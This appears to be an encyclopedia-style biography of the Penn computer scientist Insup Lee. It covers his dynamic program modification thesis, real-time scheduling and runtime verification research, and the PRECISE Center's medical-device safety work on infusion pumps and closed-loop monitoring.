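# Insup Lee: career, research and the PRECISE Center at the University of Pennsylvania

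## Education, posts at Penn and professional service

Insup Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia. He has taught there since 1983 and has directed its PRECISE Center, a research group on embedded computing, since 2008. He works on software that controls physical equipment, and on ways to show that it is correct and safe and runs on time. Much of that equipment is medical, though his later work also covers vehicles and other machines with some autonomy.

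### The terms of the field

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse has entered. A small computer inside the pump runs the motor, reads the sensors and sounds the alarms. This computer is an *embedded system*, meaning that it is built into another device to control it. It is also a *real-time system*, because its results must be correct and arrive by a deadline. If air enters the tube, the software has to stop the motor before the bubble reaches the patient, and a correct stop command that comes two seconds late is a failure. The processor doesn't have to be fast, but it must always meet its deadlines.

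The full system also includes the patient, whose breathing slows as a painkiller builds up in the blood, and a finger monitor that sends oxygen readings over a network to the pump. This makes it a *cyber-physical system*, one in which software, networks and physical processes act on one another. An engineer can no longer determine whether the patient is safe by examining the software alone, because safety also depends on how the body responds to the drug and whether network messages are lost.

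*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property. For the pump, the property might be that the motor never runs while the air alarm is on. The model would list the pump's possible states and the events that move it between them, and the proof would cover every sequence of events the model allows, which testing cannot do. But if a real sensor can stick and the model doesn't include a sticking sensor, the proof doesn't cover that failure. *Runtime verification* partly fills this gap by checking the system against a formal specification while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, follows the pump's actual events and reports when they break the rule. It checks only the run that takes place, and it may catch a violation only as it happens.

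The pump's processor has to divide its time among several jobs, which different teams may have written. One team might supply the motor control and another the alarms. Each can analyse its own part and summarise how much processor time that part needs, such as a given number of milliseconds in every hundred. *Compositional scheduling* means using these summaries to prove that the whole system meets its deadlines, without analysing the parts again.

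The recent work uses two more terms. A *learning-enabled component* is a part of a system, such as a neural network, that learned its behaviour from data. In the pump, it might estimate from the oxygen readings whether the patient is in danger. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so the component is hard to compare with a specification. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The top claim might be that the pump does not overdose patients on a hospital ward. A proof, a set of test results or a monitoring record would support each of the narrower claims under it. The use matters because an argument that holds on a ward with nurses nearby may fail in a patient's home.

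### Wisconsin and DYMOS

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Lee earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics with honours at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in May 1977. He then earned a master's in computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in December 1978 and a doctorate there in May 1983. He was teaching programming to undergraduates by the autumn of 1978, and later taught operating systems and compilers. In the summer of 1979 he spent two months in Seoul as a visiting research assistant at the Korean Institute of Science and Technology, on a scholarship from an association of Korean scientists and engineers in America. He led that association's Philadelphia chapter in 1990 and 1991.

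His dissertation, *DYMOS: A Dynamic Modification System*, was about how to change a program while it runs. Ordinarily a programmer stops the program, edits the source text, compiles the new version and restarts it, losing whatever the program held in memory. This is at most a nuisance for a payroll program, but a telephone exchange or a controller in a chemical plant cannot stop so easily. For these systems, it would be useful to install the new code while everything else keeps running.

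Code is difficult to replace while it is in use. Programs consist largely of procedures, named blocks of code that call one another. When one procedure calls a second, the computer saves the caller's local variables and a return address, the place in the caller's code where execution will resume. If a programmer replaces a procedure while it is partway through running, the computer's position in the old code may not correspond to anything in the new code, and the variables are still laid out in the old way. The same problem arises if the procedure has called another and is waiting for it to return.

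One remedy is to wait until the procedure is idle and then direct all later calls to the new version. But the wait may never end, because the main loop of a control program typically runs from the time the device powers up until it powers down. Waiting for one procedure is also not always enough. Suppose the infusion pump's old software passes the dose rate between procedures in millilitres per hour and the new software uses milligrams per hour. If a programmer replaces the procedure that receives the rate before the one that sends it, the patient gets the wrong dose in the interval, even though each procedure is correct on its own. The two have to change together, when neither is in use, and the update also has to convert any rate already stored in memory. In a real-time system, all of this must fit between deadlines.

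Wisconsin's computer science department issued Lee's *DYMOS* (1983) as its technical report 503. A two-page paper of the same name, Cook and Lee's *DYMOS* (1983), appeared that March at a symposium on high-level debugging in Pacific Grove, California. The venue suggests one use for the idea, repairing a faulty program without losing the state that exposed the fault. Toby Bloom, whose adviser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was Barbara Liskov, was also working on this problem. That same month she completed a report on replacing modules in a distributed program, one whose parts run on several computers. Bloom wrote in *Dynamic Module Replacement in a Distributed Programming System* (1983) that most earlier research had aimed at static program structures that were easy to modify. Dividing a program well makes it easier to edit, but does not by itself let anyone change it while it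 is running.

Robert P. Cook, Lee's co-author on the short paper, was probably also his doctoral adviser. Lee's page on Neurotree, an academic genealogy site with user-submitted entries, names Cook as his adviser, but the site is not a strong authority. It lists only 12 of Lee's doctoral students, and its automatic matching credits him with toxicology papers on copper nanoparticles in rats. The joint paper is better evidence because it covers the subject of the thesis and came two months before the degree, though co-authorship alone does not prove that Cook was his adviser.

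Lee's later research on runtime checking is loosely connected to DYMOS, since both depend on knowing what a program is doing at a given moment. He did not make a career of program updating, but two of his students took up the theme. Peter Gebhard wrote a master's thesis in 2017 on secure updates for internet-connected consumer devices, and Tang Zhang's 2021 doctoral dissertation used runtime verification to support software that adapts itself.

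### Posts and teaching at Penn

Penn hired Lee as an assistant professor in July 1983, two months after he received his doctorate. He became an associate professor in July 1989 and a full professor in July 1997. He took a secondary appointment in electrical and systems engineering in September 2003, and has been the Cecilia Fitler Moore Professor of Computer and Information Science since September 2005.

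He has another secondary appointment, in the medical school's Department of Biostatistics, Epidemiology, and Informatics. His CV's employment list omits it, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Short Biography* of him includes it, as did his *Insup Lee* page in the engineering school's directory in November 2026. The directory then still listed him as holder of the Moore chair, director of PRECISE and co-director of Penn Health-Tech, a university centre for medical devices. According to his CV, which is more likely to be right on this point, the Penn Health-Tech post ended in June 2020. The medical school had already given him its Deans' Distinguished Visiting Professorship in January 2019, and he lectured there on the "Internet of Medical Things", meaning medical devices that share data over networks.

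Lee has also held posts in South Korea, as a visiting professor at Korea University from March to June 2008 and as a distinguished adjunct professor at DGIST, a science and technology institute in Daegu, from 2012 to 2017. Most of the visiting fellows he has hosted at Penn since 1993 came from Korean universities and research institutes.

Outside the university, Lee consulted for two small companies, Computer Command and Control Company from 1989 to 2000 and Fremont Associates from 2004 to 2010. With Computer Command and Control, he worked under a federal small-business grant on software tools for specifying and verifying distributed real-time systems. With Fremont, he worked on tools to simulate and analyse designs in an industry-standard language for describing embedded systems.

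The courses on Lee's CV follow the shift in his interests fairly closely. In the 1980s he mostly taught operating systems, the software that shares a computer among programs. A seminar on real-time computing followed in 1989. In 1994 he introduced an undergraduate course on distributed and real-time systems, using equipment funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder. The course that best matches his research is Embedded Software for Life-Critical Applications, which he taught every autumn from 2010 to 2020 and again in spring 2022. It covers software whose failure can kill, such as that in a pacemaker or an infusion pump. He also ran the senior design projects for seven academic years from 2008. One team he supervised, in the class of 2010, won the engineering school's competition with a project on "smart alarms".

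By February 2023 Lee had supervised 34 doctoral dissertations, the first in 1987 and the latest two in August 2021. He co-supervised 20 of them, six with Oleg Sokolsky, who had joined him as a research associate in 1998. Other co-supervisors included a statistician and a physician. Three of the dissertations won the department's annual prize for the best thesis: Richard Gerber's on a model for distributed real-time systems, Mahesh Viswanathan's on the foundations of analysing software as it runs, and Insik Shin's on a compositional framework for real-time embedded systems.

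The dissertation titles show roughly how the group's research changed. Those from the late 1980s and the 1990s are largely about mathematical languages for describing processes that take time and compete for resources. Scheduling and runtime checking become more prominent after 2000. BaekGyu Kim's dissertation of 2015 is about developing safe software for an infusion pump, David Arney's of 2019 is about proving safety properties when medical devices work together, and Sangdon Park's of 2021 is about estimating uncertainty "toward Safe AI". Andrew West's, one of the outliers, is about detecting damage in open collaboration projects. A paper by West, Lee and others on link spam in Wikipedia shared a best paper award in 2011.

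### Offices, committees and journals

Lee was programme co-chair of the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium in 1992 and its general co-chair in 1993. He later served on the IEEE Computer Society's Technical Committee on Real-Time Systems, long the main professional body for researchers in the field, as vice chair in 2001 and 2002 and as chair in 2003 and 2004. In December 2008 the committee gave him its Outstanding Technical Achievement and Leadership Award.

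A decade later, in June 2015, he was elected chair of SIGBED, the ACM's special interest group on embedded systems. This was his main ACM office, and he held it until June 2019. He had served since 2008 on the steering committee of CPS Week, an annual gathering of conferences on cyber-physical systems that draws members of both societies, and he co-chaired the 2013 meeting in Philadelphia. From 2015 he also chaired the steering committee of the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems, which ACM and IEEE sponsor jointly.

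These offices brought little formal power over research, but a chair of this kind can decide which conferences meet in the same week and who sits on their committees. Those decisions have a real influence on a field that draws on control engineering, networking and software verification. Lee was early to the field and co-chaired an NSF workshop on cyber-physical systems in October 2006, when the term was still new.

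In 2006 and 2007, Lee also served on a technical advisory group on networking and information technology for the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In December 2013, the National Research Council, then the operating arm of the US national academies, appointed him to its Committee on 21st Century Cyber-Physical Systems Education, where he served through 2015. By then he was teaching cyber-physical systems, bringing together material that students would otherwise have learned in separate departments.

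Lee first served as an editor of established journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Computers* from 1995 to 2000 and *Formal Methods in System Design* from 1996 to 2017. He has been founding co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Computing Science and Engineering*, published by a Korean society, since 2007, and took the same role at *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare* in 2018. The ACM journal, whose first issue came out in March 2020, gave medical computing researchers a place to publish within the ACM's own series. Before that, they might have had to choose between a clinical journal and one on embedded systems.

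In October 2022 SIGBED gave Lee its first Distinguished Leadership Award, citing his promotion of "cross-fertilization of ACM and IEEE communities" in cyber-physical, embedded and real-time systems. The award recognises his work as an organiser, which is also reflected in the offices he has held. He was made a fellow of IEEE, the ACM and the American Association for the Advancement of Science for technical work, mainly on scheduling and on checking programs as they run.

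## Scheduling and runtime checking: the research behind the fellowships

IEEE made Lee a fellow in 2001 for "contributions to the specification languages and verification tools for real-time systems". The citation doesn't name the languages, but the most likely candidate is ACSR, the Algebra of Communicating Shared Resources, which grew out of work that Lee and his student Richard Gerber began in the late 1980s. His two later fellowships recognized different work. The ACM's 2017 citation, which the University of Pennsylvania printed in its almanac, credits him with "theoretical and practical contributions to compositional real-time scheduling and runtime verification". According to Lee's CV, the American Association for the Advancement of Science cited his "foundational" contributions to the same two subjects in 2022.

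### ACSR and the missed deadline

A process algebra is a small formal language for describing programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Its operators put steps in order, offer a choice between steps, or run two processes in parallel. Exact rules determine which steps are possible next, so a computer can work through everything the described system might do. Gerber and Lee (1989) pointed out in *Communicating Shared Resources* that most models of the time left out the processors and other resources that processes need. These resources affect the timing of a real-time system, as does the time its processes spend waiting for one another. Scheduling theory dealt with competition for the processor but mostly ignored messages between processes.

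ACSR covers both. Time advances in ticks of a single clock, and a *timed action* lasts one tick and uses a set of resources, each at a stated priority. The action {(cpu, 1)} is one tick on the processor at priority 1, and the empty set is one tick of idling. Events, such as sending or receiving a signal, take no time. Lee, Philippou and Sokolsky (2007) explain in *Resources in process algebra* that all the processes must take their tick together, and no two may use the same resource in the same tick. When two possible actions compete for a resource, the higher-priority one rules out the other.

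Suppose two tasks both need the processor now. If the second can idle for a tick, the first runs and time moves on. If neither can idle, no next tick is possible and the model is stuck, which is called deadlock. Lee and colleagues used deadlock, usually a fault that designers try to remove, to detect missed deadlines.

They describe each periodic task as a pair of processes. One does the work: it waits for a start signal, then in each tick either uses the processor or idles if a more urgent task has it. The other is a dispatcher, which sends the start signal once every period and cannot delay it. The task can receive the next signal only after it has finished its work. If it is still working when the signal is due, the dispatcher is stuck, and because all processes have to tick together, the clock stops for the whole system.

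An infusion pump, for example, might have a motor task that needs one tick in every two and an alarm task that needs two in every three, with the processor always running the task whose deadline is nearest. The motor task runs in the first tick, the alarm task in the second and third, and the motor task again in the fourth. Both tasks are now due by the end of the sixth tick, but only two ticks remain for one tick of motor work and two of alarm work. At least one task will be unfinished when its next start signal is due, and the model will deadlock. An engineer can follow the steps leading to the deadlock to see how the system missed the deadline.

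Lee and colleagues proved that a set of tasks described in this way meets all its deadlines if and only if the model contains no deadlock. The harder part was proving that only a missed deadline could cause a deadlock, since any other cause would produce false alarms. Engineers can therefore check timing by searching a finite set of states. The group also wrote software for such analyses, including VERSA, which can check whether a detailed model behaves the same way as a simpler model of the requirements. The group applied this method to railway crossings. A later version of the algebra, PACSR, gives each resource a probability of failure, so engineers can calculate how likely the system is to be able to take a given step.

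Simple addition is enough to find the fault in the pump, because ½ + ⅔ is more than 1 and the processor is therefore overloaded. ACSR becomes useful when the tasks also wait for each other's messages, or need a sensor or a network link as well as the processor, because addition alone may then give the wrong answer. But each search covers only one choice of execution times and periods, and the number of combined states can multiply with every task added. For a large system built by several teams, it would be much better to avoid analysing all the tasks together.

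### The periodic resource model

Insik Shin, whose doctoral dissertation Lee supervised, worked with him on a way to avoid this. Their *Periodic Resource Model for Compositional Real-Time Guarantees* (2003) reduces the interface between a component and the rest of the system to two numbers. The system guarantees the component Θ (theta) units of processor time in every period of Π (pi) units. The component's team can then check its tasks against that guarantee without knowing what else runs on the processor. In several earlier schemes, the scheduler that divided processor time among components had to know the deadlines of the tasks inside each one.

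The guarantee fixes how much time the component gets in each period, but not when in the period it gets that time. With 1 unit in every 5, the component might run in the first unit of one period and the last unit of the next, and wait 8 units in between, 4 in each period. In general the longest wait is 2(Π − Θ), and a safe analysis has to assume that the component's tasks start just as this wait begins.

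The *supply bound* is the least processor time a component is guaranteed in any interval of length t. To calculate it, Shin and Lee (2008), in *Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Framework with Periodic Model*, set k to (t − (Π − Θ))/Π, rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of 1. When t lies between (k + 1)Π − 2Θ and (k + 1)Π − Θ, the component is receiving its share and the supply bound is t − (k + 1)(Π − Θ). Otherwise, the bound is (k − 1)Θ.

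The *demand bound* is the most work that the tasks can require within an interval of a given length. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling (EDF), the processor always runs the ready task with the nearest deadline. Each task's deadline is the end of its period, so a task that needs e units every p units adds e to the demand each time another p units pass. The component meets every deadline if and only if demand never exceeds the supply for an interval of the same length, and it is enough to check intervals up to the least common multiple of the task periods.

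A component might have two tasks, one needing 2 units of processor time every 20 units and the other needing 3 every 30. Each task uses 10% of the processor, so together they use 20%. A guarantee of 1 unit in every 5 also provides 20%, so it looks sufficient. Demand rises only at times 20, 30, 40 and 60, so these are the only times to check.

| Interval length | Demand | Supply from 1 in every 5 | Supply from 2 in every 5 |
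| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 60 | 12 | 11 | 22 |

The smaller guarantee just meets demand at times 30 and 40 but falls one unit short at 60, while a guarantee of 2 units in every 5 is enough. In the worst case, the smaller guarantee gives the component nothing for the first 8 units of time and then one unit in every five. The eleventh unit arrives between times 58 and 59, and the twelfth only after 63. Supply and demand grow at the same average rate, so the component never makes up the time it lost at the start.

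It is also wasteful, because it reserves 40% of the processor for tasks that use 20%. Much of the waste comes from rounding up to whole units. If the system can divide time more finely, 12/11 of a unit in every 5 passes the test and reserves just under 22%. Changing the period also helps, since 1 unit in every 4 passes and reserves 25%. Some excess is hard to avoid because the component has to be safe even when its share arrives at the worst moments. In one of Shin and Lee's examples, the tasks use 26% of the processor and the guarantee has a period of 10. The component then needs 28% under EDF and 35% under rate-monotonic scheduling, a simpler method that gives tasks fixed priorities, with the highest going to those with the shortest periods.

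Shin and Lee also derived faster tests that a running system could use to decide whether to accept a new task. These tests are safe but less precise. For the two tasks above, the faster EDF formula requires about 1.47 units in every 5, while the exact test requires 1.09. In simulations with 2 to 64 tasks, the length of the guarantee's period affected the excess most, and shorter periods wasted less.

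I would be cautious about that last result, because the model assumes that interrupting one task to run another costs nothing.

Every switch on a real processor takes time, so repeatedly shortening the period would eventually lose more to switching than the tighter guarantee saved. The model also assumes a single processor and independent tasks that repeat at known intervals and have known execution times. Lee's students returned to several of these points. Arvind Easwaran's 2008 dissertation dealt with multiple processors, and Meng Xu's 2013 master's thesis added overheads to the analysis. In *Improving Resource Utilization for Compositional Scheduling using DPRM Interfaces* (2010), Jaewoo Lee and colleagues reduced the excess by describing a component's needs with two periodic guarantees instead of one.

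The model's main attraction is that guarantees combine easily. A guarantee of two units in every five has the same form as a task that needs two units every five, so the system's scheduler can treat the whole component as one task. Under EDF, a processor with no other work can meet any set of guarantees whose shares total no more than 100%. If the pump's motor component has 40% and its alarm component has 28%, both fit. The alarm team can later rewrite its code without anyone having to analyse the motor component again, as long as the new version passes the test against the same guarantee. A group of components can also receive a guarantee of its own, so the same method works at higher levels.

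The 2003 paper won the best paper award at that year's IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium. In December 2025 the symposium gave it an Influential Paper Award, which Lee collected in person. The PRECISE Center (2025) announced that the paper had "transformed hierarchical real-time scheduling". Lee directs the centre, so its praise is not independent, but the symposium's award after 22 years is good evidence of the paper's lasting influence. Shin completed his dissertation in 2006 and later joined the faculty of KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea.

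### Monitoring and Checking

A scheduling proof assumes an execution time for each task. If the motor code sometimes runs longer than assumed, the proof no longer applies, and the same is true of any proof about a model that the finished program doesn't match. Lee's other main line of work was checking the program itself while it runs. The Monitoring and Checking project (MaC) began in 1997 with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Lee worked on it with his Penn colleague Sampath Kannan, with Oleg Sokolsky, and with Moonzoo Kim and Mahesh Viswanathan, two doctoral students he and Kannan co-supervised. Kannan, Kim and colleagues (2004) presented MaC as a bridge between formal verification and testing.

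The idea came from program checking, a method for confirming a program's answer without trusting the program. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply the factors together. The method suits programs that compute a mathematical function and then stop. A pump controller keeps running, and mathematics doesn't define its correct behaviour, so someone has to specify it. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* (Kannan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how the framework divides the specification between two languages.

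An engineer might want to check that the pump's motor never starts while there is air in the tube. The engineer writes this rule in MEDL, the Meta-Event Definition Language, using *events*, which happen at an instant, and *conditions*, which hold for a period. "Air found", "air cleared" and "motor start" are events. "Air present" is a condition that begins with "air found" and ends with "air cleared". The rule is violated if "motor start" occurs while "air present" holds. The rule doesn't refer to the program's code. The engineer connects the events to the code in a separate file, written in PEDL, the Primitive Event Definition Language. There, "air found" might be a variable becoming true, and "motor start" might be a call to a procedure.

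Java-MaC, the version of MaC for Java programs, uses the PEDL file to determine what to observe. It inserts probes, small pieces of extra code, into the compiled program wherever the variable changes or the procedure is called, so it doesn't need the source code. When the variable becomes true as the pump program runs, a probe sends the new value to the *event recogniser*, which identifies this as "air found" and passes the event to the *checker*. The checker records that air is present. If a probe reports a call to the motor procedure before the air has cleared, the recogniser passes on "motor start", and the checker raises an alarm.

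The distinction between events and conditions matters when the checker receives no report. It then treats an event, such as a motor start, as not having happened, and a condition, such as the state of the air, as unchanged. Both inferences depend on the probes catching every relevant change. The rules refer only to the past, so the checker never has to account for what the program might do later. The work it does for each report is proportional to the length of the rule and doesn't depend on how long the program has been running.

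Kannan and colleagues regard the separation of the two languages as one of the project's most important ideas. If programmers rewrite the pump's code, they have to update the definitions of the events but can keep the rule. Kannan and colleagues are less satisfied with the decision to run Java-MaC's checker separately from the program. This was meant to keep the program from having to wait for each check, but storing and sending the reports often took longer than checking them on the spot would have. As late as 2019, the researchers knew of no systematic study of this trade-off.

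A monitor of this kind can detect violations of *safety properties*, which say that something bad never happens, because any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. It cannot disprove a claim that the alarm will eventually sound, because the alarm might still sound later. Adding a deadline makes the claim checkable, but a checker that uses only the timestamps on incoming reports can detect a missed deadline only when a later report arrives. If the program misses its deadline and then stops sending reports, the checker will never detect the violation unless it also has its own clock.

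A monitor checks only the run that takes place, so a pump that has worked correctly for a month may still contain a fault that appears when two alarms coincide. This limitation is especially awkward for probabilistic properties, such as a requirement that a system miss no more than 1% of its deadlines. In *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, Sammapun, Lee and colleagues (2007) noted that statistical analysis needs many samples, while a monitored run provides only one. They devised a way to obtain many samples at run time and tried it on wireless sensor networks.

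An alarm may also come too late to be useful. The project originally justified monitoring on the grounds that formal verification could not yet handle large programs, so engineers would have to check at run time what they could not prove in advance. By 2019 Kannan and colleagues considered this inadequate for safety-critical systems, because detecting that a system has become unsafe doesn't make it safe. One response is to act on the alarm automatically. In an early experiment, they had the checker switch control to a simpler, trusted controller when the system reached the limits of safe operation. Another response is to predict violations, which is more practical for physical equipment with an accurate model than for software in general.

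Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof, such as how noisy a sensor is or how closely a neural network's new inputs resemble its training data. If an assumption fails, operators can no longer rely on the proof, though the system may still be safe. For the pump, a monitor could time the motor task and warn operators if the task exceeded the execution time used in the scheduling analysis.

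Java-MaC was first presented in 2001, at the first workshop on runtime verification. The workshop grew into an annual conference, which in 2019 gave the five authors its Test-of-Time Award for the 2001 paper, according to the University of Pennsylvania. By then Kim and Shin were at KAIST, and Viswanathan was at the University of Illinois.

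## The PRECISE Center, its people and its work on medical devices

The PRECISE Center (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering) became the base for much of Lee's joint work with colleagues in control engineering and medicine. He needed their expertise because a scheduling proof can show that a pump will act on a stop command in time, but not how quickly a patient's breathing will fail.

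### How the centre began

Lee was already leading a mixed group of this kind in 2000, eight years before the centre opened. That year DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave Penn $2.2 million for work on software for *hybrid* systems, in which a program that changes in steps controls something that changes smoothly, such as the speed of an aircraft. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, Lee's fellow investigators were the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, the electrical engineer George Pappas, the mechanical engineer Vijay Kumar and Oleg Sokolsky.

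Medical devices soon became another shared interest. Lee, who ran Penn's Real-Time Systems Group, co-organised a planning workshop on medical device software in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2004. He chaired the full workshop in Philadelphia in June 2005. Researchers who later joined the centre also began working with Toyota and the Air Force Research Laboratory that year.

The opening of PRECISE in September 2008 therefore formalized collaborations that were already under way. In *Welcome to PRECISE!*, Lee says its purpose is to bring together computer scientists and electrical engineers to study how machines interact with the physical world through their computing systems. Some Penn pages call him its founder and others its co-founder. Co-founder is probably right, since his own biography uses it and Penn's list of his news describes him as a "founding member".

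The members hold their professorships in the two departments and work together on grants, seminars and a master's programme in embedded systems. In August 2012, Lee, Pappas, Sokolsky, Rahul Mangharam and three others won $4.8 million from DARPA to design control systems that can withstand attacks. Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* (2023) reports that the centre had received over $60 million in outside grants. It supported more than 40 doctoral students and 12 postdoctoral fellows in an average year, and a third of its publications had co-authors from elsewhere.

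Companies give the centre money and problems to work on, and they hire its graduates. The centre has held an annual industry day since 2013. In a PRECISE Center brochure, Toyota engineer Ken Butts wrote that the company struggled to find students trained in all the relevant disciplines. Brochures include only favourable testimonials, but Butts described a specific need.

### The main collaborators

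Sokolsky's work overlaps most with Lee's. He began as a research associate in Lee's group and later joined the faculty. He co-authored papers on the process algebra and the runtime monitors, and nearly all the medical work described below.

Alur had changed the field before the centre existed by devising *timed automata* with David Dill in the early 1990s. These are diagrams of a system's states and transitions with clocks attached, and the centre's medical projects rely on them heavily. Pappas brought control theory, which explains how a physical process responds to commands and measurements. Mangharam worked on pacemakers and on the pump that an oxygen sensor can stop. By August 2024 he was a professor in both departments.

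Linh Thi Xuan Phan works on timing and security guarantees for embedded and distributed systems, and was an associate professor of computer science in November 2024. She and Lee wrote a 2019 paper with other researchers on allocating the resources of a multicore processor, which won a best paper award. James Weimer, an engineer who specialised in medical systems and their security, had left for Vanderbilt University by August 2023.

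### The Generic Infusion Pump

After surgery, a patient may be able to press a button to receive a dose of an opioid painkiller from a pump. This is called *patient-controlled analgesia*, or PCA. It suits people whose need for pain relief varies, but too much of the drug can stop their breathing. The pump limits the size of each dose and the time between doses, but *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) lists several ways patients still receive overdoses. A nurse may enter the wrong setting or overestimate how much the patient can tolerate, or someone may load the drug at the wrong concentration. A visitor may also press the button when the patient is too heavily sedated to press it, which bypasses a natural safeguard.

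Faulty software adds to the danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and 14 of the recalls were in the most serious class. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, but the FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who entered 10 could have set it to 100.

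By then Lee's group was already working with the FDA and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland on the Generic Infusion Pump project. Researchers from Penn and the FDA had published a joint paper on it in 2007. They wanted to give manufacturers a public model of a pump, with safety requirements, that they could check their own designs against. The FDA mentioned the project in April 2010 when it launched its initiative to improve infusion pumps.

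The researchers began by listing the ways a pump could hurt a patient and tracing each to its possible causes. They published this hazard analysis in *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009). They then turned the hazards into requirements. For example, the pump must not give a normal single dose while an alarm is active.

The researchers next modeled the pump's controller, showing its states and what moves it from one to another. They translated this model into timed automata for UPPAAL, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, and translated the requirements into logical formulas. The formula for the alarm rule is true if there is no reachable state in which the pump is handling a dose request while an alarm is on. If UPPAAL had found such a state, the researchers could have corrected the model before anyone wrote the pump's code.

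A second program, TIMES, generated code from the verified model. The researchers wrote more code by hand to connect it to the motor and sensors of a Hospira LifeCare pump, and used a smartphone as the control screen. They then compared the pump's behaviour with the model's and found no violations in their tests.

The proof covered only a small part of the pump's safety. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2012) sorted the project's 97 requirements into four groups.

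| What the researchers could do | Requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify it in UPPAAL | 20 | No normal single dose during an alarm |
| Formalise it, but not verify it without a more detailed model | 23 | After a fault, the pump stops without finishing its stroke |
| Check it only in the finished pump | 31 | A user can program the flow rate of a single dose |
| Not formalise it, because it was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | 23 | Breaks in a slow flow should be "minimal" |

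The 20 verified requirements mostly concern the order of events. The model left out calculations such as how much drug remains in the reservoir, so the researchers had to check those by ordinary testing. A pump could therefore meet all 20 requirements and still deliver the wrong amount of drug. Trying to formalise the other requirements was still useful, because the team noticed that nobody had defined "minimal".

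The UPPAAL model also assumes that computation takes no time. This caused no trouble with the pump, but *Challenges and Research Directions in Medical Cyber–Physical Systems* (Lee, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2012) reports that when the group used the same method on a pacemaker, the generated code missed its timing tolerances. The researchers measured the slow operations, changed the model so that these started earlier, and verified it again. The new code passed. They called this process "somewhat ad hoc" because they had no general way to choose a change or to tell whether any change would work.

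### Stopping the pump before the patient is in danger

A pump with correct software still cannot detect that someone has loaded the wrong concentration, but a sensor on the patient may detect the effect. Lee, Sokolsky, Mangharam and their students Miroslav Pajic and David Arney worked with Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital on a design that uses such a sensor. A pulse oximeter clipped to the patient's finger measures heart rate and blood oxygen. It sends the readings over a network to a computer called the supervisor, which can stop the pump.

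The design divides the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions. The supervisor orders the pump to stop when the patient enters the alarming region, and the pump has to stop before the patient reaches the critical one. *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS* (Mangharam and Pappas, 2012) gives the worst-case delays as 1 second for the oximeter, 0.5 for the network, 0.2 for the supervisor, 0.1 for the pump to process the command and 2 for it to stop, a total of 3.8 seconds. The handout for the talk adds another 10 seconds for the drug to affect the patient, for a total of 13.8.

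The total must not exceed the shortest time in which a patient could pass from the start of the alarming region to the critical one. They give a formula for this time instead of a single figure. In their simplest model, the oxygen level falls quickly at first and then more slowly towards a lowest level C, at a rate set by a number α (alpha). If the alarm level is H₁ and the critical level is H₂, the time available is

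T = (1/α) × ln((H₁ − C)/(H₂ − C)).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm level is 90%, the critical level 80% and the lowest level 70%, and that the patient's distance from the lowest level halves every minute. Going from 90% to 80% halves that distance from 20 points to 10, so T is 60 seconds and a delay of 13.8 seconds is safe. Lowering the alarm level to 85% would reduce false alarms but cut T to about 35 seconds. For a patient who deteriorates three times as fast, T would be 20 seconds with the higher alarm level and less than 12 seconds with the lower one, which is shorter than the delay.

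The researchers didn't settle where the alarm level should be. They used a range of values for each feature of the patient and took the shortest resulting time. This let them replace the patient's continuous changes with a time limit, which UPPAAL can handle. They then checked that the model patient never became critical, that the pump always stopped after an alarm, and that the oxygen level eventually recovered.

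If the network fails, the stop command may never arrive. The researchers therefore replaced "start" and "stop" with permission to run for a limited time. The supervisor calculates how long the pump can run before the drug reaches a safety limit, and the pump stops after that time unless it receives new permission. A lost message leaves the patient in pain for a while, which is much less dangerous than an overdose. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a later design in which the supervisor sends each device a list of future commands. If a device receives nothing new, it works through the list and then enters a fail-safe mode.

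The main weakness is the model of the patient. It assumes a linear relationship between the amount of drug in the blood and the vital signs, but real patients vary in more complicated ways. The 10 seconds allowed for the drug to act also looks short, because intravenous morphine can take several minutes to have its full effect on breathing. Stopping the pump doesn't remove the drug already in the body. Lee and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the oxygen level may fall only after the patient has come to harm. Monitoring exhaled carbon dioxide would give an earlier warning, but it costs more and is more intrusive.

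The method is also harder to apply to insulin, because blood sugar can be dangerously high as well as low, so stopping the pump isn't always safe. When the group programmed a hospital's insulin guidelines into a controller and tested it on simulated patients, some had low blood sugar or large swings.

### Connecting devices from different manufacturers

The pump design needs an oximeter and a pump that can communicate, and hospitals often buy these from different companies. Goldman led the Medical Device "Plug-and-Play" programme, which promoted open standards for connecting them. In 2007 CIMIT, a medical technology centre in Boston, gave his team, which included Arney and Lee, its Edward M. Kennedy Award for Health Care Innovation. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues report in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* that the pump design also won first place among the scientific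 exhibits at that year's meeting of the American Society of Anesthesiologists.

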